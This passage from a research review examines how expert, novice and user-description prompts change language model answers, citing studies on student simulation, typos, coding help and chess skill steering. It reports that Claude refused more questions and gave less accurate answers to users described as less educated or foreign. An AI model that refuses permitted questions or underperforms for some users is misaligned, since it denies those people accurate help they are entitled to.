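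A persona therefore seems to change the kind of answer a model writes more reliably than it changes the model's skill at the task. A user who asks for a cardiologist's view tells the model something about the reader as well as the writer, so a longer, more technical answer is sensible. Such an answer also risks including specific claims without support. Ji and colleagues read 321 answers in which the largest Qwen model had made such claims, and found that about a third of the claims were statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions.

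### Roles chosen after the results

Zheng and colleagues calculated how accurate a model would be if someone always picked the best of the 162 roles for each question, and the result was far above the score with no role. Trying that many roles would raise this score even if no role suited a question better than another, so the gain doesn't show that every question has a right expert. If each role had an independent 2 percent chance of producing the correct answer, at least one of the 162 would succeed 96 percent of the time. The same arithmetic let Codex solve 70 percent of its problems with a hundred tries at each. The answers from real roles overlap a great deal, so the effect is weaker than in this example, but it still raises the score.

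A role can score well by chance, so a fair test chooses the role before seeing the answers. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of choosing, including a classifier trained on 70 percent of the questions to predict the best roles for the rest. Most methods barely beat picking a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse than random. If roles had large, stable benefits, the classifier should have found some of them.

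Khan and colleagues provide a second test. They ran GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano with each of eight roles, and separately let each model choose the role it thought best. On AQuA, the best of the eight roles scored 86.2 percent with mini and 78.0 percent with nano, slightly above the best scores without a role, 85.0 and 76.0. When the models chose their own roles, they scored 78.4 and 70.9. The best of eight roles gained one or two points, while a role chosen in advance lost five to seven, so the gain looks much more like luck than an effect of expertise.

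Some selection also went into the role-play dialogue. Kong and colleagues say they chose the most immersive of ChatGPT's replies accepting the role, but they also compared versions of the prompt on AQuA, one of the benchmarks on which they report gains. "You are a math teacher" scored 57.1 percent, a more flattering description 60.2, and the two full dialogues 61.4 and 63.8. A plain statement of the role accounts for 3.6 points (nine questions) of the 10.3-point gain on AQuA.

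### Length and ceilings

Expert prompts are longer than plain ones, and the answers to them usually are too. In the study by Xu and colleagues, expert answers averaged 138 words and plain ones 108. A one-line instruction to imagine being an expert left the average at 109, so the extra words came from the detailed descriptions, not the word "expert". GPT-4 may have preferred the expert answers partly for their length. Ji and colleagues checked this for their Qwen models by keeping only pairs of answers of similar length. The gain in expert depth fell from 0.97 to 0.46 points, and the gain in completeness from 0.69 to 0.23, so about half or more of the apparent improvement came with longer answers.

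The persona's length also matters. Hu and colleagues wrote each persona in several lengths, and the longest hurt performance most on MMLU and helped most on MT-Bench. Two people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same expert if one tested a one-sentence persona on exam questions and the other tested a paragraph-long persona on open-ended requests.

Hu and colleagues also tested two *reasoning-distilled* models, which had been trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, R1. All twelve personas raised these models' ratings for reasoning, coding and science, the subjects that dominate R1's training examples. The twelve included a critic and a safety monitor, so a persona doesn't need to claim skill in the subject to have this effect. A matching expert did no better than a random persona, so comparing only "expert" with "no persona" on these models would have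 made the whole gain look like an effect of expertise. Hu and colleagues think that any long, structured text at the start of the prompt triggers the style of reasoning the models had learned.

Scores near the maximum can hide a real benefit. ChatGPT already solved more than 97 percent of the problems in the two benchmarks where Kong and colleagues found no gain. The GSM8K scores that Khan and colleagues report also hardly change with a role, and mostly stay between 85 and 90 percent. The test itself may be partly responsible for that ceiling, since GPT-4.1 scored 86.8 percent without a role and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 87.9 percent. When a larger model can't beat a smaller one, an expert label probably can't raise the score either. But a ceiling can't explain the results on MMLU, where the models of Hu and colleagues averaged 71.6 percent and their accuracy fell despite plenty of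 room to improve.

### An assistant that is already competent

A chatbot's later training may already make it behave as a capable assistant by default, so "You are an expert" adds nothing. If the model is already performing near its best, a role can do little to improve its answers but can easily make them worse. This would explain why the average effect on accuracy is close to zero and why a wrong or irrelevant role can do harm.

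The explanation also predicts that models with weaker defaults should gain more, but the evidence for this is poor. In the results of Ji and colleagues, Llama 3.3 had by far the shallowest answers without a role and gained almost nothing. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the largest Qwen started within 0.05 points of one another but gained 0.53, −0.01 and 0.96. The four Qwen models gained about the same, although the largest was a hundred times the size of the smallest. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from expert descriptions written for each question, the opposite of the prediction. How a developer trained a model to respond to a role probably matters more than how good the model is without one.

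None of these studies directly tested whether the default assistant is the reason an expert label does so little. Zheng and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, so they can't show how instruction tuning changed the effect of a label. A base model has no default assistant to fall back on, and an expert's name at the top of a document should give it information about the author. The Copilot experiment, which used a well-known developer's name, came closest but was too small to settle the question. A larger experiment could give the same questions, with and without an expert's byline, to a base model and to the chatbot made from it. If the byline helped only the base model, the default assistant would explain the label's small effect.

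## What happens when the prompt names a novice

Naming a child, a beginner or a weak student in the prompt may make a chatbot's answers worse, even if naming an expert does little to improve them. Some people want this effect, because a model that performs like a real ten-year-old could be used to test exam questions or help trainee teachers practise. The novice in these prompts is the supposed author of the answer, not the user who asks the question.

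Researchers measure whether accuracy falls at all, whether it falls to the level of the person named, and whether the model makes the mistakes that person would make. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which 90 percent of ten-year-olds answer correctly, and 50 hard ones, which 30 percent do. The average child scores 60. A model that knows every answer can also score 60 by getting 40 questions wrong at random, but it will then do about equally well on both halves, so a teacher couldn't use it to find out which questions are hard for children. Its wrong answers may not match the children's either. If most children who miss a question pick the same tempting option, a model that picks at random among three wrong options will pick that one only a third of the time.

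### Simulated children

Psychologists know roughly when children acquire certain abilities, which makes age a convenient test. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. Each conversation ended in a *false-belief task*, which tests whether a child understands that other people can believe something untrue. In one such task, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the cupboard, but three-year-olds often choose the drawer. Most children get it right by about four and a half.

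The simulated children generally did better with age, and their language grew more complex. But GPT-4 was too good at the Maxi task, with a high share of right answers even as a one-year-old. One simulated infant replied "Cup-cup! Choco!", which sounds like a one-year-old but names the correct place. The scores are also rough, partly because the design allows only 12 plainly worded conversations for each combination of model, task and age. Milička and colleagues also counted only answers that chose between the two relevant options, which excluded simulated infants who babbled or didn't know.

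The plain prompt declared the child's age. Another version had the model explain how children's understanding develops before it continued the conversation. A third demonstrated the age without mentioning it, by opening with about 100 lines of real talk between a parent and a child of that age. Milička and colleagues are inconsistent about how well these transcripts worked. In the abstract they say GPT-4 was too accurate with them, but in the discussion they call them the most effective method. Both claims seem partly true given their conclusion that the transcripts and the plain prompt suited GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 did best with the explanation.

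The explanations could also go wrong. In one reply, a simulated two-year-old answered "Cupboard!", and a note in brackets explained that a child that young doesn't grasp that Maxi missed the move, and so expects him to look where the chocolate was last left, "i.e., the cupboard". The note describes the child's limitation correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it, so the simulated child passes a test it was supposed to fail.

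Salewski and colleagues used a task that leaves no room for baby talk. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, chose ten times between two slot machines in the role of someone of a given age, and saw the payout after each choice. A good player balances exploiting the machine that has paid best so far against exploring the one it knows less about. Payouts rose with the persona's age up to 20 and showed no significant trend from 20 to 60. To see how the style of play changed, Salewski and colleagues fitted

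$$P(\text{machine 1}) = \Phi(\beta_1 V + \beta_2 U)$$

where $V$ is the difference between the machines in estimated value, $U$ is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability. Between 2 and 20, older personas gave more weight to value and less to uncertainty. Psychologists have found the same shift from exploring to exploiting as people grow up.

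Carelessness alone would shrink both weights towards zero. So if the weight on uncertainty was positive to begin with, the younger personas weren't just choosing more randomly but losing money in a way typical of children. However, Salewski and colleagues compared only the direction of these trends with earlier research on children, so their results don't show that a simulated seven-year-old plays at the same level as a real one.

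### Matching a school grade

To test calibration, researchers need scores from real people on the same questions. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, took 489 multiple-choice questions from a US national school assessment, which publishes how many students in grades 4, 8 and 12 chose each option. They placed 11 models on the students' scale with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

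$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta - b}}{1 + e^{\theta - b}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73 percent. They then converted each model's ability into a percentile among students in that grade, so a model that simulates the average student perfectly lands at 50. These are some of the maths results, without a persona and then with a prompt to answer as an average student in the grade:

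| Model | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 79.5 → 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 96.1 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 63.7 → 57.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.7 → 66.1 | 52.6 → 50.8 | 48.6 → 66.5 |
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 95.1 → 99.3 |

GPT-3.5 looks well calibrated in grades 4 and 12 but is far too weak in grade 8. The scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, hardly changed. Llama 2 matched the average twelfth-grader in maths only when it wasn't asked to, because its normal ability happened to be at about that level. In grade 4 reading, Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th, roughly the level of random guessing.

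The persona lowered the percentile in 49 of the 66 combinations of model, subject and grade. But the number of combinations within ten points of the average student rose only from 6 to 16.

Srivatsa and colleagues adapted some of their prompts from Benedetto and colleagues (2024), who had found that a one-sentence description let GPT-4 imitate weak, average and strong test-takers, though unevenly. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) notes that those prompts needed adjusting for each model. The wording probably matters a great deal. The prompt that changed scores most in the school study explicitly told the model to consider whether an average student would get the question right and, if not, to give the most likely wrong answer.

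Prompts with less guidance can have almost no effect. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models, counting one model with and without reasoning as two, questions from a medical licensing exam, a reading test and both halves of the SAT, the US college admission test. The prompts told each model to answer as a weak, average or strong student, but deliberately said little about what such a student is like. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. Qwen2.5-7B, which had collapsed in the school study, scored 89.5 percent on SAT maths with no persona and 90.0 percent as a weak student. The two studies used different questions, but a model with a stable idea of a weak student should have got worse in both.

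### The same questions and the same mistakes

A simulated student with the right score is of little use for testing exam questions unless it also fails the questions that real students fail. Li and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty for the models from which models got it wrong, and compared these estimates with results from real test-takers. The rank correlation was 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT maths, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4 percent were answered correctly by at least 90 percent of the models. A weak-student prompt that barely changes accuracy can't do much to correct this mismatch.

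Researchers have had more success by giving the model more than an ability level. Lu and Wang (2024), as described in *Take Out Your Calculators*, gave GPT-4 profiles of what each student knew, and the questions its simulated students found hard matched those that real students found hard. Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues, in *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning*, improved the match with real response patterns by putting examples in the prompt. A third approach uses models of different strength as the weak and strong students, instead of simulating them. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a study that did this for a database course and reached a correlation of 0.348 with real difficulty, explaining about 12 percent of the variation.

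A profile specifies where a student makes mistakes. Without one, a model prompted to act as a "weak student" can make plausible mistakes that are wrong for the purpose. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), the models produced a wider variety of errors on problems that students struggled with more, but their code was also less like the students' own. According to *StudentSim* (2026), Scarlatos and colleagues found that simulated students differed systematically from real ones in both solve rate and type of error.

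Strong models imitate novices much better when the prompt names the exact misconception. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, tested 30 known misconceptions about Python with two questions on each. In one example, a program checks whether a list has any items and then checks the first one. Python skips the second check when the list is empty, but a student who believes it always performs both will predict a crash. Told to answer as someone with the misconception, Claude Opus 5 gave the matching wrong answer to 58 of the 60 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol to 57. Qwen3-coder, an open model trained for programming, did so for only 27 and answered 32 correctly. In its written reasoning, it started with the misconception, then switched to solving the problem.

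Yeltekin attributes this to training on correct code. That explanation fits the comparison with the general-purpose Qwen3 of the same size, which gave the matching answer to 52 questions, but not the smallest pair of Qwen models, where the coding version followed the misconception more often than the general one. Half the questions are true-or-false, so any wrong answer to them counts as following the misconception.

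### A weaker mind or an instruction to err

The strongest models were the best at simulating novices in Yeltekin's study. Predicting what a program would do under a false rule takes skill, since the model has to apply the rule exactly and ignore what it knows about Python. That suggests a different reading of all these experiments, in which the model works out, as an expert would, which wrong answer the prompt calls for, without representing a weaker mind.

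Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the underlying problem the *competence paradox*. Models can't forget how to solve a problem, so their expert knowledge shapes even the answers they give as novices. Yuan and colleagues ask that a simulated student make the same mistake wherever its misconception applies, across similar questions and throughout a conversation, and perform at its normal level everywhere else. They ran no experiments, but their conditions are a good way to tell the two readings apart. A student who doesn't understand fractions fails at fractions however the teacher phrases the question, while a model that is only producing errors to fit the prompt may fail at fractions in one answer and long division in the next.

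Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested stability over a conversation. Seven models played a student who had just given a wrong answer, and then received one of three kinds of feedback. It explained the student's actual misconception, explained a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of students who then switched to the correct answer, the score is

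$$F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A student who switches only when the teacher addresses the real problem scores 1. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched 91 percent of the time after the right explanation, 89 percent after the wrong one and 73 percent after none, and scored 0.10. Qwen3 4B switched at least 92 percent of the time whatever the feedback, and scored 0.01.

The models seem to have been just following the prompt, since they gave up the mistake as readily as they had adopted it. The test is a little harsh, though, because the prompt gave the model the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to guess which belief to defend. The test also had no real students for comparison, and a child who hears "that's not correct" sometimes does find the mistake without help.

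Other results fit less well with the idea that the model is just obeying an instruction to do badly. Vicuna-13B explored more when it played a small child, though nobody asked it to, and the transcripts that helped GPT-3.5 mentioned neither an age nor a mistake. A model that plays worse without losing any knowledge could also be doing more than following an order to fail. For example, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Dumb* that a chess model set to a low rating still represents the features of the board that it fails to act on.

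### What an asymmetry would mean

If novice personas reliably lower scores and expert personas rarely raise them, that alone doesn't show that the default is already near the best a prompt can reach, because part of the asymmetry arises simply from scores being easier to lower than to raise. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 85. A prompt that tells it to fail can take 80 points off, because the model can avoid every correct answer it has. No prompt can supply the answers it lacks, except by luck. The same asymmetry would appear in a model that had no estimate of anyone's skill.

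The failure of expert prompts to improve output is therefore the informative result, and novice prompts are a check on it. A model that ignored every label would not improve after "expert" even if it had plenty of room to. A drop after "novice" shows that the model reacts to labels about skill, which makes the lack of a gain after "expert" more meaningful. But this check works only if the drop comes from the same process that an expert label would use. A drop caused by an instruction to give wrong answers isn't evidence of whether the model could have improved.

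The evidence for the asymmetry is also weaker than it looks. The large drops come from the school study, which had no expert personas, and most of the null results for experts come from studies of other models on other tests. Li and colleagues tested both weak and strong student personas on the same questions and found almost no asymmetry. Across their 84 combinations of model and exam, the weak-student prompt lowered accuracy in 47 and the strong-student prompt raised it in 39. Chance alone would give about 42 in each case. The average changes were −0.17 and −0.02 points respectively. GPT-3.5 scored higher on SAT maths as a weak student (75.0 percent) than with no persona (72.7 percent).

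This suggests that merely stating a level of ability, high or low, changes these models' scores very little, and that the big drops depend on how explicitly the prompt asks for mistakes. It doesn't prove that stating a high level and stating a low level have equally large effects, because a strong student is not an expert and many of these models were already scoring above 90 percent. A better experiment would use questions that the model gets right about half the time by default. It would show the model work by real weak and strong students on other questions, without describing either as weak or strong. If the weak work lowered the score and the strong work left it unchanged, the drop couldn't be due to an instruction to make mistakes.

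## How the user's own apparent skill changes the answer

In an ordinary chat, unlike in the novice studies, the novice is more often the person asking, and the model should know more than they do. The user's apparent skill could still change the answer in two ways. The model could continue in the user's register, so a clumsy question gets a clumsy reply. Or it could infer who will read the reply and simplify it for them, as a doctor does for a patient.

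Simplifying an answer shouldn't make it wrong, because the right option in a multiple-choice question is the same for every reader. If accuracy does fall, the cause may be register, but it may also be training. Developers train chatbots using people's ratings of answers, and a rater who believes a myth may prefer an answer that repeats it. A model could learn from this to give people who seem uneducated the answers they would like.

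### Users described as less educated

Perez and colleagues (2022) told models that the user was "very educated" or "very uneducated" and asked them TruthfulQA questions. The uneducated user got less accurate answers. But the paper reported no scores for a user with no description, so it isn't clear whether the uneducated user got worse answers than normal or the educated user got better ones.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short first-person biography before each of the 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. The biographies included a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, Jimmy from small-town Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, a Russian villager who writes broken English. All three models they tested did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for the less educated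 users than with no biography.

Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in dialect and hobbies as well as schooling. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also wrote pairs of biographies with very similar wording and identical hobbies that differ only in education. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| User | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | Claude Opus, TruthfulQA | Claude Opus, SciQ | Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B, SciQ |
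|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 81.0 | 96.2 | 78.2 | 95.6 | 44.1 | 88.7 |
| US, more educated | 79.9 | 95.4 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 48.5 | 67.4 |
| US, less educated | 79.1 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 91.7 | 45.7 | 74.3 |
| Iran, more educated | 80.4 | 96.0 | 77.4 | 94.8 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| Iran, less educated | 80.2 | 95.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 50.1 | 66.0 |

Only Claude behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Its SciQ score was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the educated one, and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the educated one. GPT-4's scores hardly changed, so its earlier losses may have come from the dialect, the broken English or the hobbies. Llama 3 lost 12 to 23 points on SciQ with any biography and did worse for the educated American than for the uneducated one, so it seems to have reacted to the extra text rather than to the user's education.

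Refusals probably explain much of Claude's drop in accuracy, since a refusal doesn't count as a correct answer. Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when the prompt had no biography. Across the five such biographies with published scores, accuracy fell by about 11 points on average while refusals rose by about 7, although the two averages don't cover exactly the same users. In one case, Claude refused to tell a user described as an uneducated Russian which bombs release a much larger share of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but it answered "nuclear" when the prompt had no biography.

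Claude's replies show the effects of both register and audience. In one refusal, it explained that the question's terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience in his small village, which is a judgement about the reader. In other replies, it took on the user's voice. It correctly told Alexei, in broken English, that the diagram in his question was a bar graph. When a rural American asked about amniotic eggs, it replied as a country mechanic who had never heard of them. Copying a user's register can therefore preserve the answer or ruin it, depending on whether the model also imitates the user's lack of knowledge.

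Developers have since replaced all three models. The closest tests of newer models concern code and find smaller effects. Researchers also look for the user's traits in models' internal states. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), for example, uses linear probes on Gemma and Llama models to predict traits such as the user's education level.

### Spelling mistakes and non-native English

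Misspellings had no clear effect in the Copilot test, and in a chat, models mostly don't copy the user's errors into their replies. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then collected replies from 34 open models. Poor spelling and grammar in the requests didn't carry over to the replies. In a smaller test on three models, however, weak organization and vocabulary did carry over.

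Mistakes in a request can still lower accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in 10 percent of the words in each question. Replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 84.5 to 70.6 percent, and swapping adjacent letters lowered it to 56.9. With neighbouring-key errors, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 over four benchmarks fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent, and from 90.5 to 75.8 with extended reasoning turned on. Inserting "um" and "you know" made almost no difference.

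If the model were giving worse answers because the user seemed careless, both the typos and the filler words should have had some effect, since a careless writer might produce either. Zhu and colleagues instead attribute the lost accuracy to tokenization. They argue that a typo breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, which draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question. To test this, they restored the original tokens and attention pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B and recovered 71 percent of the lost accuracy. But this intervention nearly restores the clean question, so accuracy would also have recovered if the model had inferred a careless user.

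Japanese provides a better comparison, because a typist can easily pick the wrong character with the right sound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) reports that these homophone errors lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. Replacing characters with unrelated ones, which hides the intended word, lowered it much more. Both kinds of error look careless, so the larger drop probably comes from the lost meaning. Typos also hurt every model on the legal questions in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), some far more than others.

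Non-native phrasing can lower scores more than typos do. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* simulates beginners' English from speakers of eight languages. GPT-5.2 scored 85.7 percent on the original MMLU questions and between 68.8 and 73.7 percent on the rewritten ones. The heaviest typos alone lowered its score only to 80.8 percent. On a test of following instructions, typos did more harm, lowering the score by 25.5 points, compared with 14.1 for non-native phrasing. Combining the two usually lowered scores more than either did alone, but on MMLU the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

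These figures may overstate the effect on real people. Someone who can pose a graduate-level law question probably knows more English than a beginner, and rewriting the question in beginner's English may remove distinctions that the answer depends on. There is less evidence on dialect. The same paper cites earlier studies in which dialect lowered performance, but Jimmy's biography can't isolate the effect of dialect, because he also says he had little schooling.

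People rated how well Zhou and colleagues' translations kept the original meaning, and the average was 4.13 out of 5. A one-point improvement in one aspect of a request, on a four-point scale, went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the reply's quality on a five-point scale. Using a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. Going from the worst to the best level of one aspect would therefore add at most about 0.4 points. "Content" was among the aspects that mattered most, and requests at its lowest level were meant to have vague or off-topic ideas. The grader also judged each reply against a full translation of the original request, so a model that answered a vague request reasonably could lose marks for leaving out details it had never seen.

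### Coding help for juniors and seniors

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, kept the request complete and changed only the description of the user. They gave two models 1,055 competitive programming problems. The prompt either had no description or told the model that it was assisting, for example, a Brazilian woman with one year of experience. The 18 descriptions covered three nationalities, three genders, and junior and senior developers.

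Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6 percent of the problems with no user description and 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points fewer with each of the 18 descriptions. Only one drop was significant after correction for multiple tests. Eighteen drops out of 18 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because every comparison uses the same baseline run, and a lucky baseline would make every description look worse. Comparing juniors with seniors avoids this problem. Scores fell by an average of 2.2 points for juniors and 1.1 for seniors, and the senior description scored higher in eight of the nine pairs that differed only in experience. This suggests that the user's stated experience has a real effect of about one point.

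Gemini's code changed more in form than in correctness. Gupta and colleagues scored it on a maintainability index, which falls as code gets longer and more complex. The average was 75.6 with no description of the user, 2 to 4 points lower for seniors and 5 to 10 points lower for juniors. They suggest Gemini wrote longer, more explanatory code for juniors, as it would if it were adapting to the reader. A beginner might prefer that code despite its lower score. Gemini also opened many replies with greetings such as "Hola". Gupta and colleagues had tried five ways of describing the user and kept the one that drew the most such references, so less prominent descriptions may have weaker effects.

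With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the result was the opposite. It solved 36.7 percent of problems with no description of the user and 41.2 percent on average with one, and all 18 gains were significant. But 275 answers with no description, and about 203 for each described user, were cut off before they were finished. The published percentages imply that these counted as failures. Among finished answers, the pass rate was 49.6 percent with no description and 51.0 percent with one, so most of the apparent gain comes from fewer answers being cut off.

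### Wording or missing information

Real beginners also leave things out of their requests. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, asked 120 students who had taken one programming course to describe simple functions to a model. The students saw only example inputs and outputs, so they couldn't copy a description, and software tested the resulting code. They struggled even though the problems suited their level, and many blamed their own wording.

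In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how wording affects results, using 953 prompts by 80 students. They swapped one technical term at a time, for example "whole number" for "integer", and had two Llama models write 200 programs for each version. Most effects were small. Some swaps did harm, such as "print" for "return", but that one changes what the function is supposed to do. Replacing students' loose terms with standard ones didn't reliably help.

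To study the information in prompts, Lucchetti and colleagues listed the facts a model needed for each problem, which they called clues. One problem was to calculate the total of a grocery bill with tax. A student described the calculation correctly in an unpunctuated, lower-case sentence, but the model's code failed because it didn't round the result. When the student added a sentence about rounding, still in lower case, the code passed. Among students' final attempts, 86 percent of the prompts with every clue succeeded, compared with 40 percent of those missing at least one.

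That gap exists partly because the researchers chose the clues by looking at what successful prompts tended to contain. Problems with more clues may also be harder. Replacing one term leaves the rest of a prompt sounding like a beginner's, so the swaps only weakly test whether models respond to an overall impression of skill. A stronger test would rewrite whole prompts in an expert's style without adding any clues.

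Still, missing information can produce a large gap between the success rates of skilled and unskilled users, even if the model ignores skill. Suppose experts include every clue in 80 percent of their prompts and beginners in 40 percent. With the success rates above, experts would succeed 77 percent of the time and beginners 58 percent. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the model gives experts better answers because they seem skilled.

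### What usage data show

Records of real conversations have the same problem. Anthropic's January 2026 *Economic Index* report analysed a million Claude conversations from November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's prompts and each reply. The average estimates for prompts and replies correlated at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. Anthropic concludes that how people prompt Claude affects how well it can work for them.

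Countries whose users write more sophisticated prompts get more sophisticated replies, but this correlation doesn't establish that the model responds to the user's apparent skill. This would also happen if those users simply asked about harder subjects, since a question about contract law and its answer both take education to understand. One model rated both the prompts and the replies, which could inflate the correlation, and averaging over countries can make a loose relationship between individual prompts and replies look very tight. A more sophisticated reply isn't necessarily better. Claude's estimated success rate was 70 percent on tasks that need less than a high school education and 66 percent on college-level tasks, and it was lower in countries whose prompts took more education to understand.

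In a March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months wrote prompts at a 6 percent higher education level and had a 10 percent higher success rate than newer users. Their choice of tasks and their country didn't account for the difference in success. Anthropic suggests that early adopters may have been more sophisticated from the start, or that people may learn by using the system. Learning which details to include, for example, would raise their success rate even if Claude's answers didn't depend on how skilled they seemed.

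## What chess models show about adjustable skill

With code and conversation, researchers can rarely say exactly how skilled a prompt's author was, or separate the author's skill from the difficulty of the request. Chess makes both much easier. Players have ratings, a chess engine can grade every move, and millions of games exist as text that a language model can learn from. Researchers can therefore test whether a model that only predicts text estimates the author's skill, and whether a model that plays badly has lost its knowledge of the game or isn't using it.

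### Ratings, engines and game records

The usual measure of playing strength is the *Elo rating*, which rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the expected score of player A against player B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. Equal players expect to score 50 percent, and a player rated 200 points higher expects 76 percent. This is the Rasch model from the school tests, with an opponent in place of the question and a different unit.

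*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) gives the normal range of chess ratings as 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals. It reports that a player rated 2500 ranks above 99.6 percent of players on Lichess, a popular chess website whose games most of these models learn from. A single rating leaves out a lot about how someone plays, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes the rating scale as robust in practice for sorting players.

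The strongest chess engines, such as Stockfish, estimate each side's chance of winning. Researchers can therefore measure how much a move hurts a player's chance of winning by comparing the chance after that move with the chance after the best move.

A game record looks like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", where each entry gives a piece and the square it moves to. A language model can play by reading the record so far and predicting the next entry. The record contains no comments or spelling mistakes, so the moves are almost the only sign of the players' skill. A rating written above the game would be a declared cue.

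### Estimating skill from moves alone

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million Lichess games. The models learned only to predict the next character in each game record, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. All 100 of its games that Karvonen sampled had departed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so it wasn't replaying memorized games.

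To find out whether the model had learned anything about skill, Karvonen trained linear probes on its internal state, a list of 512 numbers at each layer. He used the states from turns 25 to 35 because skill is hard to judge earlier in the game. The first probe predicted White's rating with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Even the untrained network's error was fairly small because most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close.

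Karvonen then gave the probe the easier task of telling players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe on the trained 16-layer model classified 90.5 percent correctly, and the best one on an untrained network classified 69.3 percent. Random weights still pass on some information about the text that a probe can use, so the 21-point difference measures what the model gained from learning to predict the next character. The 90.5 percent figure is a weaker measure of how finely the model separates players, because the test leaves out everyone rated between 1550 and 2050, most of the players in the data.

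This extends Andreas's result with the toy encyclopedia to games that real people played, and from belief to skill. The model learned to estimate the players' skill even though its training text never states it, probably because the estimate helps it predict moves. Probes were most accurate for skill at the last layer and for the position of the pieces at layer 12 of 16. Karvonen suggests that the model works out the position and some possible moves while it estimates skill, and that the estimate then affects which move it picks.

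### Adding and subtracting skill

A successful probe shows that the model's internal state contains information about skill, but not that this information affects its moves. To test that, Karvonen used *activation steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's internal state while it runs. He averaged the model's state over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted one average from the other:

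$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{strong}} - \bar{x}_{\text{weak}}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $x$ is the state at some layer, $v$ is the skill vector and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to apply it. What the two groups of games have in common cancels out, so $v$ points in the direction the state changes as players get better. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model play better and a negative one worse. Karvonen applied the vector at several layers and at every character of the record. If $\alpha$ was too large, the model produced random characters, so he kept only settings where more than 98 percent of its moves were legal.

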